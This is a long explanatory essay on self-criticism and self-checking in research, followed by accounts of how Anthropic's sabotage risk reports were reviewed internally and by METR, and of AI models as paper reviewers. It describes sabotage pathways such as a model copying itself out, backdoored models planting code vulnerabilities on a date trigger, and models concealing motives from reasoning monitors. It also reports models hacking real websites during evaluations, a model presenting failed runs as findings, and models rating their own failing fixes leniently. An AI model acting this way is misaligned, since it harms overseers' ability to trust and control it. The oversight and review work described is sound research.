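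Long's remedy for delay is to have a friend or manager say "You are sharing that now", whatever state the draft is in. At the time of the interview, he and his co-authors were also writing a paper only during video calls, so none of them had to face their doubts alone. But he warns against treating every bad feeling about work as a problem of habits. He has sometimes tried one note-taking app after another before realising that he didn't care about the project.

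Some people fear that they would stop working hard if they stopped attacking themselves. The philosopher William MacAskill had this fear until a therapist told him he would attack himself whether or not he was trying to improve the world. He realised he had done the same as a teenager, when he wanted to be a poet. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, used to spend half an hour in bed each morning going over his failures. He says that when he stopped, with the help of antidepressants, he got just as much done.

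These people agreed to talk about their difficulties in public, and Lempel was describing a long-standing mental illness, so their accounts can't show how common this loss of motivation is. A high rate of burnout among AI safety researchers wouldn't show that self-checking caused it, because they may also have insecure funding, work long hours and fear the technology they study. A survey would have to separate the effects of these from the strain of looking for one's own mistakes.

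### Harsh self-judgement and progress towards goals

In *The Effects of Self-Criticism and Self-Oriented Perfectionism on Goal Pursuit*, Powers, Koestner and colleagues (2011) measured how critical people were of themselves. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I tend to be very critical of myself" and, in a questionnaire about high personal standards, "I must work to my full potential at all times". They then pursued a goal of their own and reported how it had gone.

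About 300 people took part in the first three studies. Female students worked on a weight-loss goal for a week, musicians tried to improve their playing at a summer camp, and other students pursued an academic goal for a month. More self-critical people reported less progress (standardised effect d = −0.54), while people with higher standards reported more (d = +0.27). If two groups differed by 0.54, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 65% of the time.

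People with high standards tend to be self-critical too, so Powers and colleagues separated the two traits statistically. In effect, they compared people whose standards were equally high and found that those who judged themselves more harshly made less progress. An earlier study by Powers, Koestner and Zuroff (2007) suggested that rumination and procrastination might explain the link.

Self-critical people may underrate what they have done, so two further studies used other measures. In one, 105 pairs of friends, all female students, rated their own and each other's progress on academic goals. A student one standard deviation more self-critical than another rated her own progress 0.32 standard deviations lower, but her friend rated it only 0.17 lower. In the other, researchers weighed 180 pairs of adults who lived together, before and six months into a weight-loss programme. Participants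 lost 7.7 kg on average, and a person one standard deviation more self-critical than another lost about two-thirds of a kilogram less.

The effect shrank when someone other than the self-critic did the measuring. Without the statistical adjustment for high standards, self-criticism barely correlated with the friends' ratings (−0.01) or with weight loss (−0.07). The studies also can't rule out that something else, such as depression, makes people both self-critical and less productive. They are some reason for a researcher to avoid berating herself, but they don't justify checking her work less.

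Andrew Hill and Thomas Curran found a similar division in their 2016 meta-analysis of perfectionism and burnout. People who feared mistakes and other people's disapproval tended to be more burnt out, whereas high personal standards had little connection with burnout or went with slightly less of it. These traits also concern how people regard themselves, and a demanding research culture could encourage either. A supervisor sets a high standard by saying that every result must survive three serious attempts to break it, but teaches people to fear being caught by saying that good researchers don't make such mistakes.

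### Going easy on oneself after a failure

If harsh self-judgement is harmful, a kinder attitude might help, or it might make people complacent. *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (Breines and Chen, 2012) reports four experiments that tested this. In the one closest to research work, 86 Berkeley students took a vocabulary test so hard that they averaged 4 correct answers out of 10. They could then study for a second test for as long as they liked.

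Before studying, one group read that many students found such tests difficult and that they should try not to be too hard on themselves. A second group read that they must be intelligent to have got into Berkeley, and a third read nothing extra.

| Message after the first test | Average study time | Score on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Don't be too hard on yourself | 307 seconds | 7.4 out of 10 |
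| You must be intelligent | 230 seconds | 6.9 out of 10 |
| None | 203 seconds | 7.0 out of 10 |

The first group studied about 50% longer than the group that read nothing, so the message clearly hadn't made them lazy. The difference in study time between the first and second groups could have been due to chance, as could all the differences in the second test scores. The message also told students that others had struggled, which was both kind and informative about the test, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the kindness and the information.

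In the other experiments, people wrote to themselves with understanding about a personal weakness or something they had done wrong. Afterwards they expressed more desire to make amends or change than people who had listed their good qualities or described a hobby. For instance, 15 of 18 wanted to meet someone who had overcome a similar weakness, compared with 11 of the 25 who had written about a hobby.

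A longer experiment was less encouraging. In *Self-Compassion and the Pursuit of Personal Goals*, 94 university students worked towards one academic and one social goal in a four-week programme, with exercises meant to raise either self-compassion or self-esteem. The two groups did equally well on both goals, though the self-compassion exercises were more pleasant. Since every student did one kind of exercise or the other, both kinds might have helped, or neither might have. Hope, Koestner and Milyavskaya (2014), in *The Role of Self-Compassion in Goal Pursuit and Well-Being Among University Freshmen*, asked first-year students to keep a diary for a week. The more self-compassionate students seemed less upset by poor progress on a goal. This finding is about distress, which can matter even if output stays the same.

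All the people in Breines and Chen's experiments already knew about their failure. Breines and Chen point out that they did not test whether self-compassion leads people to look for bad news about themselves, which is the harder part of self-checking. A researcher who expects to forgive herself may plausibly search more willingly, or she may feel less need to search. A supervisor can still easily use the Berkeley message by telling a student whose first probe has failed that most first probes fail.

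### Whether people tune out when they are wrong

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach studied what happens after people learn that a particular answer is wrong, which is closer to criticism of the work. *Not Learning From Failure* (2019) reports five of their studies, with 1,674 people. In one, according to Chicago Booth's *Is learning from your mistakes a myth?*, the researchers asked telemarketers whether poor customer service costs American companies about $90 billion or about $60 billion a year. With only two options, being told "wrong" reveals the right answer just as surely as being told "right". The telemarketers then took a second test on the same material.

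People who had heard that they were wrong did worse than those who had heard that they were right. The telemarketers scored 48% and 62% respectively, according to the careers site The Ladders. On a similar task with unfamiliar symbols, the scores were 59% and 80%. Paying people to learn did not remove the difference. But when participants watched somebody else answer, they learned as much from that person's failures as from that person's successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their pride.

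If that is right, a researcher whose experiment fails may learn less from it than a colleague would. It might help if she presented her failed runs to the group and read other people's. However, teachers in another study that Fishbach cites kept their failures to themselves even when they could share them anonymously.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* offers a more mundane explanation for the results of the symbols task. In that task, a participant might guess that the first of two symbols stands for an animal, hear whether the guess was right, and later have to say which symbol stands for a non-living object. Someone who has learned nothing may stick with the original guess and pick the second symbol, which is correct only if that guess was right.

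Invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that 40% of people in each group learn from the feedback, and that two-thirds of the rest follow their original hunch. After success, the 40% who learned and the 40% who followed their hunch will answer correctly, a total of 80%. After failure, the 40% who learned and the 20% who abandoned their hunch will answer correctly, a total of 60%. These totals are almost exactly the real scores, even though both groups in the example learned equally well. The commentary also reports an experiment that produced the same gap without giving any feedback.

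In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently”*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that consistency can explain the result in some versions of the task, but not in their original one. In *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, Fishbach (2026) writes that the task involves two obstacles, hurt pride and a tendency to stick with one's first intuition. Both would hinder self-checking. Reassurance might ease hurt pride, but an author who sticks to her first intuition needs something that makes her work out what the failure implies.

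Other researchers have repeated the basic result. *Learning from failure* (2024) describes six experiments with 1,306 people. In some of them, participants read either that "your answer" or that "the answer" was wrong, and they learned less from failure with both wordings. A researcher may therefore gain little just from rewording "I made a mistake" as "the experiment has a mistake".

The last of the six experiments had a more hopeful result. When participants learning a rule read a short explanation of it after the feedback, failure did no harm, and in some conditions those who had been wrong learned new material better. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to learn from failure is mitigated*, also found that corrective feedback reduced the problem. An author who finds that her probe fails on geography questions could try something similar by also writing down what the failure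 reveals about the probe and what she will test next.

People can overlook the value of bad news even before anything has gone wrong. Fishbach describes a game with three closed boxes, which hold a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can learn where either the small gain or the loss is. Someone who knows where the loss is can avoid it and win 50 cents on average. Someone who knows where the small gain is does best to gamble on the other two boxes, which wins 30 cents on average. About a third of players still asked for the small gain. Their pride was not yet at stake, so they seem to have misjudged which fact was more useful. A researcher who runs the test most likely to succeed may be making the same mistake, and being kind to herself won't correct it.

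Fishbach also reports that people who try a question and get it wrong remember the answer better than people who passively study the question and answer together. A junior researcher should therefore learn more from a colleague's critique if she first attempts her own, even if hers is poor.

### Experts who ask for criticism

The strongest evidence against a general limit on fault-finding is that some people want more of it. In 2012 Stacey Finkelstein and Fishbach reported that experts look for negative feedback and respond to it more than novices do, among people learning a language, supporting environmental causes and using consumer products. Novices preferred to hear what they were doing well, and praise did more to motivate them. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022), in *You Think Failure Is Hard?*, likewise write that novices routinely avoid negative feedback.

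Finkelstein and Fishbach attribute the difference to the conclusions that beginners and experts draw from the same criticism. A beginner is still deciding whether the activity is for her, and takes criticism as a sign that it isn't. An expert has already decided, so she takes criticism only as a sign that she has further to go. A first-year student who hears that her probe detects sentence length may take it as criticism of herself and wonder whether she belongs in the field, while a researcher with ten years' experience wonders what to try next.

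On this account, the first and third views could both be right, but about different people or about the same person at different times. It would make sense to let newcomers see a few of their ideas succeed before training them to attack every one, and to tell them that a failed check means slow progress and does not cast doubt on their commitment. Fishbach says this framing sustains people's motivation to learn.

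But the feedback in these experiments came from other people, and the experts had not spent a year on the work being criticized. Experts may also be the people whom criticism never bothered much, because the others left the field. In that case, ten more years of criticism would not make a sensitive newcomer enjoy it. *Why Do I Seek Negative Feedback?* also hypothesizes that self-critical employees are particularly inclined to ask what they did wrong. If so, a manager shouldn't assume that a researcher who keeps asking for criticism can tolerate any amount of it.

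### Weighing a plan and carrying it out

Self-checking may also affect motivation by making people reconsider decisions they have already made. In a 1995 study, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Peter Gollwitzer asked some people to weigh the pros and cons of a personal decision they had not yet made, and others to plan how to carry out one they had already made. The people who deliberated were in a worse mood, thought less highly of themselves and felt more at risk of misfortune than those who planned. People who did neither exercise mostly scored in between.

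The study measured how people saw themselves and their prospects after they had thought about their own lives for a few minutes. If the result carries over to research, a researcher who has spent a morning asking whether her project is worth doing will be gloomier for a while, and can recover by planning the next experiment. That is one reason to keep the two activities apart, as Nanda recommends. The result also suggests that she should not estimate how safe her monitor is just after planning its launch, because planning made people more optimistic than they had been at the start.

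A check can discourage a researcher without doing harm, since some projects deserve to be dropped. Kappes, Oettingen and Pak (2012), in *Mental Contrasting and the Self-Regulation of Responding to Negative Feedback*, describe an exercise in which people imagine a future they want and then the obstacles in the way. The exercise makes people pursue the goal harder if they expect to succeed and less hard if they don't. Thinking about obstacles would therefore help a researcher decide where to put her effort, if her expectations are accurate.

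Criticizing oneself can distort those expectations. Suppose a researcher's project has a 40% chance of working and her next best option has a 30% chance. If she finds a flaw that lowers the first to 20%, she should switch. If she has found no such flaw but feels so incompetent that 40% seems like 20%, she will switch anyway and give up the better project. To tell the two cases apart, she can ask which fact about the project changed her estimate. If she can't name one, she could ask a colleague for an estimate before giving the project up.

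## How AI companies have their safety arguments checked

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, some employees are assigned to find holes in the company's safety arguments, and METR, an outside organization, then looks for more. Anthropic and METR have published detailed accounts of this work, which give some idea of the flaws that remained after the writers had checked their own arguments.

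### A second line of defence

Anthropic set up its Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024. The team checks whether the company's safety tests would reveal a dangerous model. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024), who leads the team, calls it a "second line of defense" after the staff who run those tests and build the safeguards. When those staff write a report on what a model can do or how well the safeguards work, the team looks for weaknesses in it. The team can object to a release but can't stop it. The final decision belongs to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, and both read the team's comments first.

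The team also deliberately trains models to misbehave so that it can study them, as biologists study mice with a disease. In one project, it trained models to insert security holes into code when the date appeared to be in the next year, and found that ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Hubinger wants to use such models to test safety arguments. An argument that a new model is safe isn't good enough if it would also apply to a model that the team knows is dangerous.

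### Six months on one report

Anthropic had promised that, once its models became capable enough, it would publish a full argument that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. It practised on Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the model contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". They used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes by itself, such as tampering with a safety experiment. Karnofsky, who had advised conscientious researchers to be a little lazier, was one of the four authors. Hubinger reviewed the report with Daniel Ziegler, the first author of Redwood's paper on the injury classifier.

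The authors first planned to make three largely separate arguments for safety. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in a thousand cases. But Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that none of them was strong enough:

- The first argument was that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage. This was doubtful for simple kinds of sabotage, because current models can do a lot of harm if nobody is monitoring them.
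- The second was that the model had no wish to commit sabotage. The authors mostly believed this, but couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation threw the model out of its usual character.
- The third was that Anthropic would notice an attempt and stop it in time. Neither Anthropic nor its main competitors had all the monitoring systems that this would require.

The authors described nine pathways to catastrophe, each beginning with something the model might do, such as copying itself out of the company or distorting decisions in a government. They collected evidence for a few dozen smaller claims, then explained in a couple of pages per pathway why the risk was low. They kept revising the list of pathways until they were fairly confident that ruling out these nine would rule out sabotage in general.

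The work took about six months. Most of the last few months were spent finding out what would happen if the model did something strange, who would see it, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The work also revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the pathways depended on it.

Anthropic had been working on safety arguments for more than two years, partly by writing safety cases for imaginary future models. Bowman says that having to work with a real model dramatically changed what the researchers focused on. They learned most about the weaknesses in their ideas by comparing those ideas with facts they had not collected before, as DeepMind's team did with its autoencoders.

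The authors also listed improvements that their own work had suggested. For example, they estimated that automatic monitoring of most internal use could cut the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could stop the model. In the published report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that the assessment of the model's goals had probably missed or misstated significant features of its behaviour. By the time the reviewers saw the draft, the authors had dropped their original plan and found many faults in the company's safeguards.

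### The answer that changed

Both sets of reviewers received the draft in August 2025. The Stress-Testing team could see everything the authors had seen. According to Bowman, it checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results itself, and disagreed with some of the framing but not with the conclusion.

METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic. It received an unredacted copy of the report and, soon afterwards, a draft of the internal review. Seeing the internal review presumably saved METR time, but it also made METR's search for flaws less independent of the internal one. Biologists estimate fish populations from the overlap between repeated catches, but a similar estimate of the remaining flaws, based on the overlap between the two lists, would probably be too low.

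METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR wrote down the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several concerned the reasoning the model writes before it answers. People monitoring the model read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but they can trust it less if training has discouraged the model from writing certain things.

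Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and wrote that METR's questions had exposed "internal miscommunications" that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It also wrote that working with METR had sped up some changes in how the company trains its models.

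Anthropic's staff could have discovered this at any time, but they thought they already knew the answer. METR needed information from inside Anthropic to discover it. A reviewer who knows less than the author can still help by asking her to prove something she takes for granted.

The review also improved the rest of the report. METR classed an objection as significant if it cast real doubt on a claim, and as critical if it was likely to overturn the main conclusion. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR classed no issue as critical in the final review, and it agreed that the risk was very low.

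### Good questions with overconfident answers

The authors made three general claims about Opus 4. They claimed that it was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it was doing during them, and had no stable dangerous goals. After each claim, they asked whether deception by the model could have distorted their evidence, as the first view recommends.

Six of METR's 12 remaining objections, including two of the three significant ones, were to the authors' answers to this question. For instance, the authors thought that a model with a hidden motive would almost certainly have revealed it in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might learn to conceal a motive without reasoning about it. The authors knew where their argument was weak, but METR thought they were too confident in their answers. Koriat's quiz volunteers also gave too little weight to objections they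 had written down themselves.

The safety argument also relied on trials in which auditors found bad behaviour that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought this was weak evidence, because the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. Planting errors is a good way to test checkers, but they may still miss subtle errors even if they find the obvious ones.

METR also complained, more generally, that readers couldn't tell which evidence mattered most. It wanted them to be told which findings would change the conclusion if those findings were wrong. Cotra's readers would have benefited from the same information about her estimate of algorithmic progress.

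Bowman and colleagues write that they largely agree with both reviews but do "not endorse every concern", and that they could have settled some of the disagreements with more time. They published anyway because they thought the subject was urgent. They don't specify in their summary which concerns they reject, so readers can't weigh their reasons. Nobody has shown that METR was right on every point where the two sides disagreed. Most of the disputes were about how much confidence the evidence justified, and no experiment has settled them.

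### A survey of sixteen colleagues

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's reports in 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

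METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic argued in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

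METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the survey's faults. The survey's most reassuring answer was “unlikely”, defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the result would have been poor evidence that the risk was very low.

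Five of the 16 participants did not choose it at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

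One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result. Anthropic's follow-up is more worrying, because it questioned only the people whose answers suggested a higher risk. Feynman described the same mistake in the physicists who came after Millikan. If three of the 11 employees who gave reassuring answers had also misunderstood the question, Anthropic would not have found out, because it didn't contact them. It could have avoided this by contacting all 16, or by asking someone who hadn't seen the answers to do the interviews.

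METR treated the follow-up as a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was also concerned about the survey's wording. Employees read in the title and opening that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effects on their work, because its own experiments with software developers had suggested otherwise.

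METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning. The company had argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but a model that did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction could speed up progress enormously and create many of the same dangers.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that without other evidence METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. METR agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

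So the authors were probably right about the risk, but their published argument didn't adequately support that conclusion. This can easily happen when people check their own work, because an author who already believes the conclusion has little reason to ask whether her survey could have produced a different one. The weakness is also harder to notice when the conclusion is correct. If Anthropic used the same survey on a model that really could replace its researchers, the answers might look just as reassuring.

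In both 2026 reviews, METR relied partly on what had happened since the release. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, and no company will have such evidence when it decides whether to release its next model. If Opus 4.6 had been dangerous, an accident during those months of public use might have revealed it.

METR published two versions of each 2026 review, one assessing the report as METR first received it and one accounting for corrections. In the later version of the May review, the miscounted answer no longer appears among the main objections, because METR expected Anthropic to fix it. If METR had published only that version, readers who skipped the appendix would have thought the authors were more careful than they were. With both versions, readers can learn over time what kinds of mistakes authors miss.

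### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Specialists draft each report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve it. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusion.

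Anthropic itself decides whether a model counts as highly capable, based on whether the model could replace the company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. METR had found the February evidence inadequate on a similar question. If Anthropic underestimates a model, it may also conclude that it doesn't need an outside reviewer to check the estimate.

In April 2026, Anthropic changed the policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who need relevant expertise and may not have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They also shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with AI companies for their income and reputation.

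Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive has already approved the report when reviewers receive it. Anthropic does not yet require reviews to be finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but says it will try to meet that timing and may later require it. It calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review.

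Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the trust had not requested an outside review, and thinks it should do so next time. Anthropic still disclosed some embarrassing facts. It had left its bioweapon filters off in contractor chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, changing it from "very low" to "low". The August report covered newer and more capable models, so the change doesn't prove that the earlier estimate was wrong.

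Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but was grateful for this one, because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to. However, he complained that the report several times conceded a version of one of his objections and then left its conclusion unchanged. METR had found the pilot report overconfident in much the same places, where it considered how it might be wrong.

Mowshowitz also objects to the use of a list of pathways, which had eight entries by August. A company that designs its defences with eight dangers in mind will have an answer to all eight, but this is little evidence that it can handle a ninth that nobody has thought of. METR had accepted the equivalent step in the pilot report. Mowshowitz had no special access to Anthropic, so an outsider can raise at least some serious objections by reading the public version carefully.

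He also questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice a misbehaving model. In some of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI, a competitor, led it to review its records.

### What reviewers can see and publish

The terms of METR's reviews varied, and the July policy sets different terms again for what reviewers can see and how much control the company has over what they publish.

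| Arrangement | What reviewers can see | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the pilot report, 2025 | The unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and answers to questions | Read the review to protect confidential information |
| METR's review of the section on automated research, 2026 | Extra documents, including the internal review and the survey questions | Remove sensitive information or veto the whole review |
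| Reviews under Anthropic's July 2026 policy | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Keep confidential information out |

Anthropic did not use its veto in the spring of 2026, and it removed nothing from METR's reviews of the pilot report or of the section on automated research. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to make sure it gets published. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. The July policy would allow this. Under it, reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

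### Reviewers who see what the company shows them

One objection to all these reviews is that the company supplies most of the evidence. For example, METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models, even though one of the arguments for safety depended on Opus 4 not being very different from earlier models. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees too, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

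Interviewing one employee is a weak check on a company's answers. If 10% of the relevant employees know that one of the answers is wrong and would say so if asked, a reviewer who interviews one of them at random has a 10% chance of finding out. With ten interviews the chance is 65%, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. Volunteers are not a random sample, since an employee with something awkward to say may be more or less likely to come forward.

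The objection is strongest when a company sets out to deceive. METR's question about training worked because Anthropic's staff investigated honestly and reported an embarrassing result. Dishonest staff could have repeated their first answer, and METR would probably not have known. But such a lie would be hard to keep secret. Anthropic promises to show each final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. METR also asked whether anyone had raised concerns through such channels, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage.

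The known failures included a misunderstanding between teams and a badly designed survey. A reviewer can find ordinary mistakes like these without catching anyone in a lie, just by asking for the details behind a confident summary.

Reviewers can also collect their own evidence. METR had measured the length of tasks that Claude models could complete, and in May 2026 it used its own tests and public experience to reach a conclusion that the company's argument could not support. This is much harder for a model that the public never uses. The August report covers Model 2, which Anthropic plans to use only internally and describes as somewhat more capable than the best model it had released. Outside researchers can test such a model only if Anthropic allows it, and they will not have months of public use to draw on.

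Close access also has a drawback, because reviewers who repeatedly work with the same company may come to share its assumptions, as internal reviewers do. METR has also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, so any flaw that METR tends to miss could go unnoticed at both companies. The companies could change reviewers from time to time and send finished reports to critics who have never worked with them.

Reviewers can also help readers judge how far to trust a review by publishing the questions they asked, including those the company declined to answer. METR did part of this in 2025. It was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist, but it published the checklist so that others could see which assumptions it had tried to confirm and suggest any it had missed.

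## Whether AI critics can take over the checking

For each review, METR needed documents and answers from Anthropic and weeks of its own staff's time. An AI critic can read a draft in minutes, as often as the author likes, and has no career that its criticism could harm. If it found most of the flaws, authors could concentrate on building, as people who hold the second view would like. But someone would still have to judge which of its objections are right and which of those matter.

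### Mistakes in published papers

AI critics are already good at finding certain mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and another removed flags that seemed false. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 of the papers by hand and confirmed 263 of them (83%). One paper, for instance, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

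Most of the 263 mistakes were minor, but the researchers thought 86 could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The checker had marked 62 of those as serious, so an author who read only the marked ones would have missed the other 24. To find out how many mistakes the checker overlooked, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

The checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, so a flag alone hardly distinguishes a bad paper from a good one. The problem is worse with weaker models. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models each flagged most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors". One of them, Gemma 3 27B, flagged almost every article. A journal editor could not use such answers to decide what to retract.

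### What the critics were tested on

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger comparison. It tested 12 AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included flipped signs, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations. The best reviewer found 71% of the astrophysics errors, and another found 81% of the machine learning errors.

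Results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. The researchers gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
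| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

An author who pastes in her draft and asks for a review may therefore get a much weaker check than she thinks. The coding agent Claude Code could run calculations in every test, but with the short request it only read the astrophysics papers and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts. It never fetched a cited paper, though it could have. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, was required to fetch cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an older model also found more errors when told to verify the manuscript, but only a quarter of them.

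For most of the 12 reviewers, less than 10% of flags were false alarms. But among the leading systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified these flags as true or false, so its mistakes could have distorted both figures.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so detection rates have probably risen. A bigger limitation is that neither study tested whether the critics notice a missing control or a doubtful interpretation, because such flaws have no agreed answer to score against. The lie-detector paper could have correct formulas, consistent tables and accurate citations even if its probe detects the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

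AI systems can make this kind of mistake themselves. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, with one attempt each and no human help, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the problem, because someone had to ask whether the failures had a more ordinary explanation, as Nanda wants authors to do. Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them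 met Epoch's standard for employees.

### A model reviewing its own work

An AI system that does research could also check it, but it may be a lenient judge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, he put it in the model's own answer and let the model continue. He defined the blind spot as

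1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when the error is the user's),

where success means reaching the right answer in spite of the error.

Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that the models corrected errors in their own text only a little over a third as often as identical errors in a user's. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently could already correct many of these errors.

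Tsui traces the problem to training data. Most examples in the usual training sets contain no words like "Wait" or "However" that might signal a change of mind, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. People also judge their own arguments more kindly than a stranger's, but that doesn't show that the cause is the same.

The planted errors overstate how much a model would gain from seeing its own mistakes as someone else's. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

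In a later study, *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix real software problems and rate their own fixes from 0 to 10. When GPT-5 did the rating in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a failing one about 99% of the time. When it rated the fix in the same reply that contained it, this fell to 89%, mainly because it gave failing fixes higher marks. Neither telling models outright that they had written the code nor giving them more time to reason made much difference.

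*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes moving the review to a separate conversation. This takes almost no extra effort, but the reviewer is still the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that as models get stronger, they become worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those of other model families. An author who wrote her code with Claude should therefore have a GPT or Gemini model review it, for much the same reason that she should choose a human reviewer from outside her group.

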